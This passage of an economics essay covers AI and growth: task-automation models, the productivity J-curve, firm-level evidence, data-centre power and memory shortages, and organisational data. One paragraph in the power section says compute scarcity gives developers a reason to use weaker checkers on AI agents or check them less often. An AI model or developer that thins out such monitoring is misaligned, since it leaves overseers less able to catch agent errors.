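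In the very long run, growth depends on whether any task will always need a person. Jones and Tonetti give rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night as examples of tasks that people will probably still do for decades. In the formula for infinite productivity, automating 95% of tasks would multiply output by about 3.6 at σ = 0.3, and growth would then depend on how quickly people got better at the other 5%. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year at a given task, a figure they chose "via introspection". If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes even in the slow case, though Balsinde (2026) puts that about two centuries away in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February. Over the next 75 years, the slow case looks almost the same whether or not some tasks will always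 need a person.

The weakest part of the exercise is the measurement of past automation, because nobody has records of which tasks American firms automated in which decade. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They had it list at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one at ten-year intervals. They call this their "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary.

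The historical results depend heavily on those answers. When Jones and Tonetti halved the rates, their minimum estimate of how much machines had outpaced people fell from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1 in the private sector, and to below zero in the software industry. These are minimums, so the true figures could still be large, but the data would no longer show that automation produced most of the country's growth.

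The draft does not rerun the simulations with halved rates, but it contains an approximation that gives some idea of the effect. Φ is a measure of how strongly growth feeds on itself:

Φ ≈ (*p* + *x*/(1−σ)) / *g*

Here *p* is how fast people improve at their tasks, *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, and *g* is the initial growth rate of total output, which Jones and Tonetti put at 3%. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth settles at a steady rate when Φ is below 1 and explodes when Φ is above 1. Φ is about 1 in the slow case and about 2 in the fast case. Halving the slow case's automation rate alone lowers Φ to about 0.6, while raising σ alone from 0.3 to 0.5 increases it to about 1.3. The slow case is therefore close to the boundary, and plausible errors in either the automation rate or σ could move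 it to the other side. Even if Φ were slightly above 1, growth would take a long time to speed up.

The forecasts have also changed between drafts, a possibility noted on the draft's front page. Jones and Tonetti forecast income in 2060 at 19% above trend in February 2026 and 13% above trend in March. In the fast case, forecast growth in 2040 rose from nearly 10% in March to 13% in the version that the blog Bayesian Investor discussed in July. Growth in the slow case stayed below 3% for decades in every version, so that conclusion is more robust than any particular figure.

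### How low σ is

Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is 0.3. They support this with other economists' estimates of how easily capital and labour replace each other:

- Gechert and colleagues (2022), who combined the results of many earlier studies, argue for an average of 0.3.
- Young (2025) finds about 0.4–0.5.
- Oberfield and Raval (2021) find 0.5–0.7.

These estimates measure how easily capital can replace labour, while σ measures how easily one task can replace another. A factory can replace a welder with a robot even if no amount of painting makes up for missing welds. Capital and labour are therefore easier to substitute for each other than tasks are, so Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits on σ.

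All of the estimates are below 1, which is fairly good evidence that plentiful cognitive work would raise output only up to some limit, but there is much less evidence about where that limit is. If σ were as high as 0.7, infinitely productive cognitive work would multiply output by 2.6 instead of 1.19. The historical results also depend on σ. At σ = 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least 57% of the private sector's productivity growth. At σ = 0.5, the figure is 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen.

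The answer may also depend on how much time firms have. When an input stays scarce for years, people look for methods that use less of it, and an observer might conclude that σ had risen. Jones and Tonetti instead model new methods as increases in productivity at the same task. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor, but σ doesn't change in the model because the soil still needs tilling.

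The assumption that every task is essential works less well when a new method makes a task unnecessary. Once a factory had a motor on every machine, nobody needed to oil overhead shafts or mend belts. Jones and Tonetti could reply that the real task was getting power to the machines, which remained essential. If tasks are defined that broadly, it is more plausible that all of them are essential, but also more likely that someone will find a much better way to do the scarce ones. The simulations may then underestimate how fast that happens.

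### Whether the bottlenecks stay where they are

Critics of these simulations mostly accept that weak links limit output, but they doubt that the same links will stay weak for decades. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task by the same proportion. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at whatever is holding them back, because improvements there are the most profitable. General Electric did this in the 1890s when it designed far more powerful motors for a single South Carolina mill.

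*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models some of this behaviour. Firms in the model can automate a task well only if they have data about it. When tasks are complements, firms put extra capital into the tasks with the least data, which partly offsets the shortage. Economists can therefore include such effort without giving up the idea of weak links. How much the effort helps depends on whether the scarce input responds to it. Digital Realty, for example, will have waited nine years for electricity in Santa Clara despite its strong incentive to get it sooner.

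Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third way of doing tasks, alongside people and ordinary machines. Companies could build as many as they could pay for, so the slow growth of the human workforce would matter less. But Jones and Tonetti's model already lets machines replace people completely at any task they are good enough at. Digital workers would change the forecast only if they were good at tasks that the model's machines are bad at, and many of those tasks are physical.

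Coey's objection to how Jones and Tonetti model tasks is harder to answer. They treat people and machines as alternatives within each task, so a better computer doesn't help someone doing a task that machines can't do. Coey thinks people often use AI as a partner in a task. An electrician who asks an AI system to diagnose a fault still has to rewire the house but may finish sooner. If AI made people 2% better each year at the tasks that only they can do, an economy with permanent human bottlenecks could keep growing at 2% a year instead of 0.5%. Coey acknowledges that "it takes a model to beat a model", and he doesn't put numbers on any of his suggestions.

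The blogger Bayesian Investor focuses on robots, and expects general-purpose ones that work as well as a typical person by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's framework and thinks it would produce similar forecasts if they assumed automation this fast. His prediction is based mainly on AI's rapid progress at software and other cognitive tasks, which he expects to carry over to physical ones. He cites two robot-learning projects as signs that better software can make up for clumsy hardware, but they are much weaker evidence than AI's record in software. He does have a point that Jones and Tonetti's data, which end between 2017 and 2023 depending on the sector, could hardly reflect any effect of recent AI.

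Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues the opposite about physical work. The paper responds to economist Pascual Restrepo's model, in which AI eventually automates all the work that the economy can't grow without. Moravec's paradox is the observation that mathematics is easier for machines than walking or handling objects. Bara's illustration assumes that physical work takes ten million times as much computing as cognitive work, and that computing capacity grows by about 22% a year. Machines then automate cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. The delay depends heavily on both assumptions, which are rough. If computing capacity doubled every year, the 80-year gap would shrink to about 23 years.

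*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode even while bottlenecks remain, as long as automation advances quickly enough.

Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that σ "ceases to matter" once human labour is no longer the weak link. This is true only if no other input becomes the weak link. The formula applies to any scarce input, and he expects other limits, such as energy, to slow growth after 2030. If electricity were essential and its supply grew slowly, it would hold back an economy full of robots just as human labour holds back the economy in Jones and Tonetti's simulations.

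## Why complementary investment takes years and distorts the statistics

The elasticity of substitution helps show how much a missing input reduces output, but not how long the input will stay missing. That depends largely on whether people can do the tasks needed to supply it at the same time or must do them in sequence. Suppose an insurer wants to use AI to settle claims. The lead times in this table are invented.

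| | Months now | Months if software is ten times faster to write |
|---|---|---|
| Write the software | 10 | 1 |
| Put old records in order | 14 | 14 |
| Train the staff | 6 | 6 |
| Get the regulator's approval | 10 | 10 |
| **All four in sequence** | **40** | **31** |
| **First three together, then approval** | **24** | **24** |

The durations of sequential stages add up, so writing the software ten times faster saves nine months out of 40. Even instant software would save only ten. If the insurer does the first three stages at the same time, they take as long as the slowest one, the records, so faster software saves no time.

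Halving the time for the records would shorten the project only from 24 months to 20, because the software would then be the slowest stage. With both improvements, the project would take 17 months. Faster software therefore saves no time by itself, but it saves three months if the insurer has already sped up its records.

Doing the work in parallel saves time on average but gives a project more ways to be late. If each of three stages has an 80% chance of finishing on schedule, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all three do is about 51%. Working in parallel can also be expensive, as Digital Realty's empty building in Santa Clara shows. Waiting for the power before building would have avoided the empty building but delayed the opening further.

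### Why suppliers and users wait for each other

The delay can be longer when different companies have to make the investments. Suppose an AI developer could spend $50 million making its model reliable on medical records, and a hospital software company could spend $50 million rebuilding its product around the model. If both invest, each earns $80 million, for a profit of $30 million. If only one invests, it earns $10 million and loses $40 million overall. Each company should therefore invest only if it thinks the other is at least 57% likely to do the same. If both are less confident than that, neither invests, even though both would profit if they did.

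Bresnahan and Trajtenberg saw this problem as common to general-purpose technologies. The technology's maker and its customers each have more reason to innovate when the other does, but no company collects the full value of its own contribution, so firms that deal with each other only through ordinary sales innovate too little and too late. A large, dependable buyer can help, as the US military and space programme did for early microchips.

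AI developers do not seem to be waiting for their customers. The customers have more reason to hesitate, because if a company rebuilds its product around this year's model, next year's model may make much of that work unnecessary.

Even when everyone invests, a new technology can reduce output at first. In 1994 Trajtenberg and fellow economist Elhanan Helpman modelled a technology that becomes useful only once it has enough complementary inputs. In their model, workers leave production to develop these inputs, so output initially stagnates or falls. Growth picks up when there are enough inputs for firms to switch to the new technology.

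### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can make this early period look worse than it is. When a firm buys a server, statisticians count it as investment, which is part of national output. When the firm's employees spend a month learning a new system or redesigning how they work, statisticians record their hours but no output, although the firm will benefit from that work for years. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how such unrecorded intangible investment distorts total factor productivity.

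Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and design a better way of working. Recorded output falls from $10 million to $9 million a year, so productivity seems to fall by 10%. If the design is worth what it cost, the ten workers are producing $1 million of unrecorded value a year.

In the third year all 100 workers go back to making goods, and the new design raises output to $10.6 million. Measured productivity is now 6% higher than at the start, but this overstates the gain because the firm is also using a $2 million asset that statisticians haven't counted. If interest and wear on such an asset come to 20% a year, $400,000 of the extra $600,000 goes to cover them. The true gain in efficiency is $200,000, or 2%. On a graph, measured productivity dips below true productivity and then rises above it, roughly in the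 shape of a J.

For growth rates, the error for one type of investment is:

true growth − measured growth = *h* × (*i* − *k*)

Here *h* is hidden investment as a share of measured output, *i* is how fast investment is growing, and *k* is how fast the accumulated stock of capital is growing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add up the errors for all types of investment. With invented numbers, the error changes like this:

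| | *h* | *i* | *k* | Measured productivity growth is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% | 30% | 10% | 0.4 points too low |
| Late | 3% | 5% | 15% | 0.3 points too high |
| Settled | 3% | 5% | 5% | correct |

In the last row, firms are still making as much hidden investment as before, but it no longer distorts measured growth because the unrecorded output and the benefits of earlier unrecorded investment cancel out.

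Nobody can observe *h* directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from share prices. If investors value a company above the replacement cost of its recorded assets, the difference may be the value of unrecorded assets. Across US companies, each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about $1 of market value, while each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with roughly $2–3. For computers, they cite an earlier estimate of as much as $12, with a wide margin of error.

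After adjusting for these hidden assets, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put US total factor productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. In the version published in 2021, they attribute the 15.9% to computer hardware and software. The widening gap means official figures understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over those 13 years. By this measure, the economy was still in the early part of the J-curve for computing decades after firms began buying computers.

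The adjustment relies on share prices, so it can overstate hidden investment. A company may also be worth more than its assets because it has little competition or because investors are too optimistic, and the method would count that extra value as hidden investment.

In the 2018 draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also considered whether AI could explain why US economic growth had slowed from 2.72% a year in 2000–2007 to 2.17% in 2010–2017. That 0.55-point drop was worth $107 billion in 2017. For AI to explain it, companies' hidden investment would have had to be about three or four times the $26–39 billion they visibly invested in AI in 2016. The researchers thought this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when companies spent far less on AI.

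Even this test is too easy, because a constant amount of hidden investment lowers recorded output but doesn't keep lowering its growth. To hold growth down by 0.55 points every year, hidden investment would have to rise by roughly $107 billion each year. The revised version describes AI's effect on measured productivity as "small but growing".

Cloud computing creates another gap in the statistics. National accounts treat AI software and computers as capital when a company buys them, but treat subscription payments for the same capability as a running cost. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the AI capital that ordinary companies use is therefore largely invisible in official data.

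### Tests on manufacturers and banks

The best direct evidence on AI comes from American factories. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) links a survey of manufacturing plants' AI use in 2021, conducted with the US Census Bureau, to records of output and employment. It also uses older census data to follow about 55,000 manufacturing firms. The surveys predate ChatGPT, so the technology was mostly machine vision, forecasting and similar tools. A companion article, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used AI in 2021.

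Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use (a measure of how widely plants differ) was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, after adjusting for size, age, other digital technology and many other factors. Because plants that adopted AI may have differed in ways the survey missed, McElheran and colleagues also used differences in whether a shortage of AI skills had limited a plant's use of AI, and estimated a productivity loss of about 44%. That estimate applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on having those skills, and they do not think it represents digitally advanced companies. It also assumes that a shortage of AI skills affects productivity only through the use of AI, which is hard to verify.

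The factories using AI also showed signs of real disruption. They held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. Older plants had the largest losses, about half of which came from abandoning management routines that had worked well. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' J-curve, measured productivity falls partly because statisticians don't count some investment, but McElheran and colleagues think most of the dip in these factories was a real loss of output while people adjusted.

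Early adopters later grew faster. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. These results exclude businesses that closed, so they are probably too favourable to AI. McElheran and colleagues also don't know exactly when each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022. They show short-run losses and faster later growth among survivors, but not whether or when a typical plant recovered its losses.

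The benefits may also have appeared in other plants. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI were about 40% more productive if they belonged to a firm that used it elsewhere. An effect this large is as hard to believe as the 44% loss. But if the direction is right, comparing plants with and without AI makes AI look worse than it was for the firm as a whole. An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve. The abstract of the December 2025 version claims only that losses preceded gains.

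A study of US banks offers much weaker evidence on generative AI. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that adopting it lowered banks' return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' money) by 4.28 percentage points. The average in the data was about 10.8%, so this would be a very large drop. Kikuchi's data initially covered 809 institutions, but the estimate is based on ten banks that adopted AI and 36 that didn't. He counted a bank as an adopter once its regulatory filings mentioned certain terms, which included "digital transformation" as well as "ChatGPT".

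The timing is also a problem, because Kikuchi dates adoption from the first quarter of 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and higher interest rates were hurting many other banks. His quarter-by-quarter results show adopters' profitability falling before they mentioned AI and jumping in the quarter when they did, which is nearly the opposite of what an implementation cost would produce. Profit also differs from productivity, since a bank can become less profitable simply by paying its depositors more interest. The study is therefore poor evidence for or against a J-curve.

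### Whether national productivity shows the upswing

In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that the United States was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase". By his estimate, productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. His main new evidence was that the number of jobs added in 2025 had been revised down from 584,000 to 181,000, even though the economy kept growing. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, contrasted this with the view of Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo. Slok saw no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the biggest technology firms, and wrote that there might not be a J-curve at all.

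The official figures since then show steady growth but no take-off:

| Period | Growth in US labour productivity |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% a year |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% a year |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* gives the figures for 2024 and 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the latest one. Productivity growth in 2025 was half a percentage point below Brynjolfsson's estimate and slower than in 2024. Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, but the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT came out.

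The newest quarter looks better, with productivity rising at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), but single quarters are unreliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put second-quarter growth at 1.4%, and the bureau later raised it to 2.1%. That revision is as large as the difference between the 1.5% and 2.2% averages. In March 2026 the bureau also raised measured output per hour for 2024 and 2025 by lowering its estimates of hours worked, without changing its estimates of output.

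Output can also grow with few new jobs for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Economists cited in The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* thought that trade and immigration policy had reduced both the demand for workers and their supply. Labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, so heavy spending on computers can raise it even if total factor productivity stays the same.

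The gains are concentrated in a small part of the economy. Bontadini and colleagues, citing their own forthcoming research, attribute about half of US growth in labour productivity to making and using software. Industries that produce software are about 6% of the economy outside farming, but they account for more than 40% of the recent acceleration in total factor productivity. Slok's claim that AI is absent from the data may therefore be too strong if it includes the companies that make AI. But gains from years of retraining and reorganisation should appear mainly in the companies that use AI, and there is little sign of that yet. Brynjolfsson himself said that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

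### How to tell a J-curve from a disappointment

National data cannot yet show whether investment in AI is in the early part of a J-curve or will never pay off. Adjusting the data for hidden investment does not resolve this, because the adjustment relies on investors' expectations. If investors are too optimistic about AI, the adjustment will count years of wasted effort as valuable output.

Data on individual companies would be more useful. If there is a J-curve, companies that adopted AI in 2023 should eventually outperform similar companies that didn't, and those that adopted in 2024 should follow about a year later. The gains should be largest where companies also paid for training and new procedures. Researchers would have to include companies that closed or gave up on AI, because data on the successful survivors alone would show a J-curve even if most adopters had lost money. They would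 also need to say in advance how long the recovery should take, because otherwise supporters of the theory could explain every disappointing year by saying that the gains were still to come.

Data on the hours companies spend on retraining and redesign would also help test whether the J-curve explains weak productivity today. A company that buys AI subscriptions and changes nothing else has made little hidden investment, so it can expect little return from such investment later. If most companies are like this, the J-curve is a poor explanation for today's weak productivity, though it could still describe what happens once they begin to reorganise.

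Bontadini and colleagues suggest also watching the quality-adjusted price of AI services and the share of income that goes to AI capital. A falling price shows that AI developers are making progress, and it gives other companies more reason to adopt AI. The income share is harder to interpret because it can fall even as use spreads, as happened with computers.

A later rise in productivity would not by itself show that AI had been worth the cost. Suppose the firm that spent $2 million redesigning its work had ended up producing $10.2 million a year instead of $10.6 million. Its recorded productivity would still have risen by 13% from the low point. But the redesign would be bringing in an extra $200,000 a year while costing $400,000 a year in interest and wear, so the firm would have done better to keep its old way of working.

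## Electric power and computing capacity

Companies can't reorganise their work around AI unless someone runs the models, which takes chips, data centres and a lot of electricity. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, roughly 1.5% of the world's total. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, which is close to the forecast it made in 2025. The largest technology companies' capital spending passed $400 billion in 2025 and was due to rise another 75% in 2026, but shortages of equipment and grid connections limit how quickly they can get new data centres running.

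The biggest data centres now need as much power as a city such as San Diego, which uses about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. In November 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, could supply about 1,037 MW to its computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the leader in September, had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Abilene campus had 824 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) draws on satellite images, permits and company statements. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong.

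### From an order for chips to a running service

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Servers built with these chips need a building with cooling, transformers to lower the voltage of the incoming electricity, and a connection to a grid with enough lines and power plants to supply them.

| What has to be in place | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Building, from empty land to operation | under 2 years at the largest sites |
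| High-bandwidth memory | about 2 years for a new factory |
| Transformers | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines for new power plants | about 5 years |
| New transmission lines | 4–8 years in advanced economies |
| Grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places |

The building time comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the transmission line figure from a 2025 IEA report, and the other figures from the IEA's 2026 work. Developers can pursue most of these steps at once, and the grid connection is usually the slowest. The last two rows overlap because a site often waits for its connection while the utility builds a new line.

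The largest sites open in under two years, even though a grid connection can take ten. Epoch AI counts from when the land is still empty, and by then the developer has probably already secured power or chosen a place with some to spare. Its ranking also leaves out planned sites until construction begins, so projects stuck in a queue don't appear.

### The queue in Texas

Long queues of requests for power are a poor guide to how much electricity data centres will eventually use. By August 2026, large customers in Texas had asked for 474 gigawatts (GW), about 90% of it for data centres, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). The state's record demand is 85.5 GW. The Texas requests are also about four times the IEA's 2030 forecast for all the world's data centres, which is equivalent to an average of 108 GW. Most of these projects will never be built,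 but engineers still have to study them.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had designed a way to study large connection requests in batches and connect only what the lines could support. ERCOT scheduled the first group, Batch Zero, for July (*New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users*, 2026). On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres waiting to connect and a halt to new connections until the audit was complete. ERCOT suspended the Batch Zero study and stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on (ERCOT, 2026).

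In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency resumed in November, shortly after he lost his bid for re-election. The resumed permits cover air pollution and stormwater, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The grid audit was still unfinished on 3 December, although Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* presented the resumption of permits as the end of the freeze. ERCOT planned to complete the audit by 10 December and present it to regulators a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised her own moratorium.

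Nobody outside ERCOT can say how much delay the pause will cause. Lauterbach, Whitehouse and colleagues, lawyers at Gibson Dunn, noted in August that ERCOT had not asked to move its 9 April 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero results but might do so later.

### Training, volume and price

A power shortage can limit how large a model developers can train, limit how much people can use AI, or raise the price they pay for it.

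At Epoch AI's default ratio for large cloud companies, a site that takes 120 MW from the grid uses 20 MW for cooling and other equipment and 100 MW for computers. If each AI chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of the server, the site can run 50,000 chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, the site could answer about 7 billion queries a day, nearly three times as many as ChatGPT's users were sending in mid-2025.

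An AI agent that reasons its way through a task in four to six calls to a model uses far more electricity, about 50 watt-hours by the IEA's rough estimate, so the same site could handle only 48 million such tasks a day. Both totals are too high, because no site runs at full load around the clock and the estimate for agents counts only the electricity used by graphics chips. But the ratio between them is nearly 150 to one, so a power shortage limits agents long before it limits simple questions.

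Training depends more on the size of the largest sites than on the world's total capacity, because a developer needs many chips working on the same model. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so power has not obviously held training back yet. Sites under construction point to slower growth. The biggest, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, a little over twice New Carlisle's present power. If chips also do 35% more computing per watt each year, roughly the average for leading chips over the past decade, the largest site's capacity would grow about 3.4-fold in 18 months, doubling every ten months. A developer could still start building a larger site, or try to split a training run between sites.

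The price of electricity has little effect on the price of using AI. Building and equipping an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt, or about $9,000 a year when spread over five years. Running a kilowatt of equipment all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $700, so doubling the electricity price would raise the total annual cost by only 7%. A shortage of computing capacity can raise prices much more, because customers bid against one another for what is available.

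Developers will pay a lot to get power quickly because the owner of finished equipment loses about $9,000 per kilowatt if it stands idle for a year. Electricity at twice the usual price is therefore worth buying if it arrives a year sooner.

### Memory, money and demand

Nadella's complaint about chips he could not plug in suggests that Microsoft lacked powered buildings more than chips in late 2025. Within months, memory was at least as scarce. Its price rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A leading AI system had less than 150 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in 2023 and should have more than 1,000 by 2027. Each gigabyte of it takes three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

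The IEA expects this shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Analysts think current production can equip about 25 GW of AI servers a year, close to the rate at which the agency expects the industry to add them. Even with unlimited electricity, companies could not build much faster over the next year or so. But power is likely to remain scarce for longer, because a memory factory takes about two years to bring into operation and a grid connection can take ten.

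Capital could also become a limit. The IEA's forecast implies $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can fund on their own, and they issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025. If lenders lost confidence, some sites with power would go unfinished. Demand seems less likely to be a limit for now, because major AI providers reported that active users had tripled and revenue had grown fivefold in a year. This growth doesn't show that revenue will eventually repay the investment.

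Power is the binding constraint at many data-centre sites, but it is too strong to say this of the industry as a whole. Data centres account for 20–30% of electricity demand in some of the places where they cluster. In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030. That would be a serious problem for the companies affected, but the grid would not delay most of the planned capacity.

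### Ways round the grid

The most direct way to avoid the queue is to generate electricity on site. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, put the pipeline of on-site gas projects for American data centres at 47 GW. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of these projects have begun land clearing or construction.

On-site gas also needs spare capacity, because a plant without grid backup must cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand itself. The IEA calculates that developers must build 30–70% more generation than the data centre needs. Turbines take about five years to arrive, so on-site gas may be no faster than waiting for the grid. The agency thinks 15–27 GW of on-site gas may be powering data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

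On-site power may also avoid some legal delays. Texas sites that generate all their own electricity and stay off the ERCOT grid may be exempt from Governor Abbott's directive, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). On-site power is less likely to help in New York, which has imposed a one-year ban on data-centre projects above 50 MW.

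A developer can also agree to use the grid only when it has spare capacity. Grid operators build for the few hours when demand is highest, and much of their capacity stands idle the rest of the time. A data centre that promises to cut its use in those hours, or to switch to batteries, may be able to connect before the utility has built new lines. This is easier for training than for serving customers, because a developer can pause a training run for an hour and lose little more than that hour, while customers waiting for an answer will notice the delay. Flexible connections are a more promising quick remedy than gas plants because they need less new equipment, but the IEA still describes them as something for grid operators to explore.

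### Cheaper tasks and heavier ones

Developers can also get more work out of the electricity they have. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

However, people also give AI more demanding tasks than simple queries. If energy efficiency improved tenfold each year, the agent's task in the earlier example would take a little over two years to need as little energy as the ChatGPT query. By then, users may have moved on to tasks that need even more energy, partly because of falling costs.

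This difference accounts for much of the disagreement over whether AI is still getting cheaper. The cost of a fixed task has fallen steeply, but a company's monthly bill may still rise because its staff have gone from asking questions to running agents. The company needs to know the cost of each task that the AI completes successfully.

Suppose an agent costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, so each success costs $5. A new model that costs $4 per attempt would lower the cost per success to $4.44 if it succeeded 90% of the time, but raise it to $5.71 if it succeeded only 70% of the time. The published energy figures are per query or attempt, so they can't be used to tell which case is more common. They are good evidence that old tasks are getting cheaper, but weak evidence about the cost of the difficult work that companies now want done.

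### Which uses have to wait

Even the IEA's constrained forecast has AI-focused data centres using three times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. If the average chip in use also did 35% more computing per watt each year, those data centres would provide about 13 times as much computing. The real increase will probably be smaller, though still large, because older chips stay in service for years and efficiency gains are slowing. Power shortages delay particular sites and limit heavy uses, such as video generation and large numbers of agents, but they are a poor explanation for why an ordinary office has not yet adopted a chatbot.

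Many safety-relevant uses of AI need little computing. A hospital that has a model check prescriptions, for example, can afford to outbid someone making videos, because the computing is a tiny part of the cost of treating a patient. But the hospital needs the service at all times, so a data centre that cuts its load at peak hours should cut other work first.

Supervising AI agents requires additional computing capacity. A developer that has a second model of the same size check everything an agent does could need nearly twice as much. When capacity is scarce, each check displaces work that a customer would pay for, so the developer has a reason to use a weaker checker or check less often.

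Scarce power does even less to stop a small group from misusing a model that already exists. A thousand of the agent tasks described above would use about 50 kilowatt-hours, less than two American homes use in a day. Limits on the largest sites could delay the training of more capable models, but this would delay useful new capabilities as much as dangerous ones.

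## Data and the knowledge inside organisations

Even if a hospital has plenty of computing capacity, a model can't check its prescriptions properly without access to a record of what each patient already takes. The model's knowledge of pharmacology comes from training data, the text and other material from which a developer builds a model. To check a prescription, the model also needs context data, information about the task at hand, such as the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines. To find out whether the checks help, the hospital needs outcome data, a record of which patients later came to harm.

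A developer can collect training data once and use it for every customer, and much of it is public. Context data belongs to each organisation and changes daily, so a developer can't supply it however much text it has gathered. Outcome data doesn't exist until somebody has acted and waited for the result. A model trained on most of the world's medical literature may therefore still lack the context and outcome data it needs to help a particular patient.

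### What longer inputs reveal

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, looked for signs of such a shortage in the way businesses use Anthropic's model, Claude. They sampled a million exchanges from August 2025 in which a customer's software sent Claude a request and received a response. They matched each exchange to a task on O*NET, a US government list of what people do in each occupation, and averaged the lengths of the inputs and outputs for each task. Inputs included everything the customer sent, such as instructions and files. Across tasks, the pattern was roughly:

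output length = constant × (input length)^0.38

A 1% longer input was associated with 0.38% more output. An input twice as long was associated with about 30% more output (2^0.38 ≈ 1.30), and one ten times as long with 2.4 times as much.

Appel and colleagues infer from the lengths of inputs and outputs that access to information may be a bottleneck. Longer outputs tend to come from more complex work, such as designing an experiment rather than answering a shopper's question. Customers pay for the text they send as well as the text they receive, so they have a reason to send only what the task needs. If complex tasks still come with disproportionately long inputs, they probably require a lot of information, and a company that can't assemble it will struggle to use Claude for them.

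The correlation is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because it compares different tasks rather than the same task with more or less information. Summarising a contract takes a long input and produces a short output, while writing a game from a one-line request does the reverse. A mixture of such tasks could produce an elasticity of 0.38 even if every company had all the information it wanted. The sample also leaves out work that companies never gave to Claude because they had no usable records. Another possible cause, which Appel and colleagues mention, is that some models perform worse on very long inputs.

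Their assumption that customers trim inputs is also open to doubt, because the same report finds that customers aren't very sensitive to cost. Among otherwise similar tasks, a 1% higher cost was associated with only 0.29% less use.

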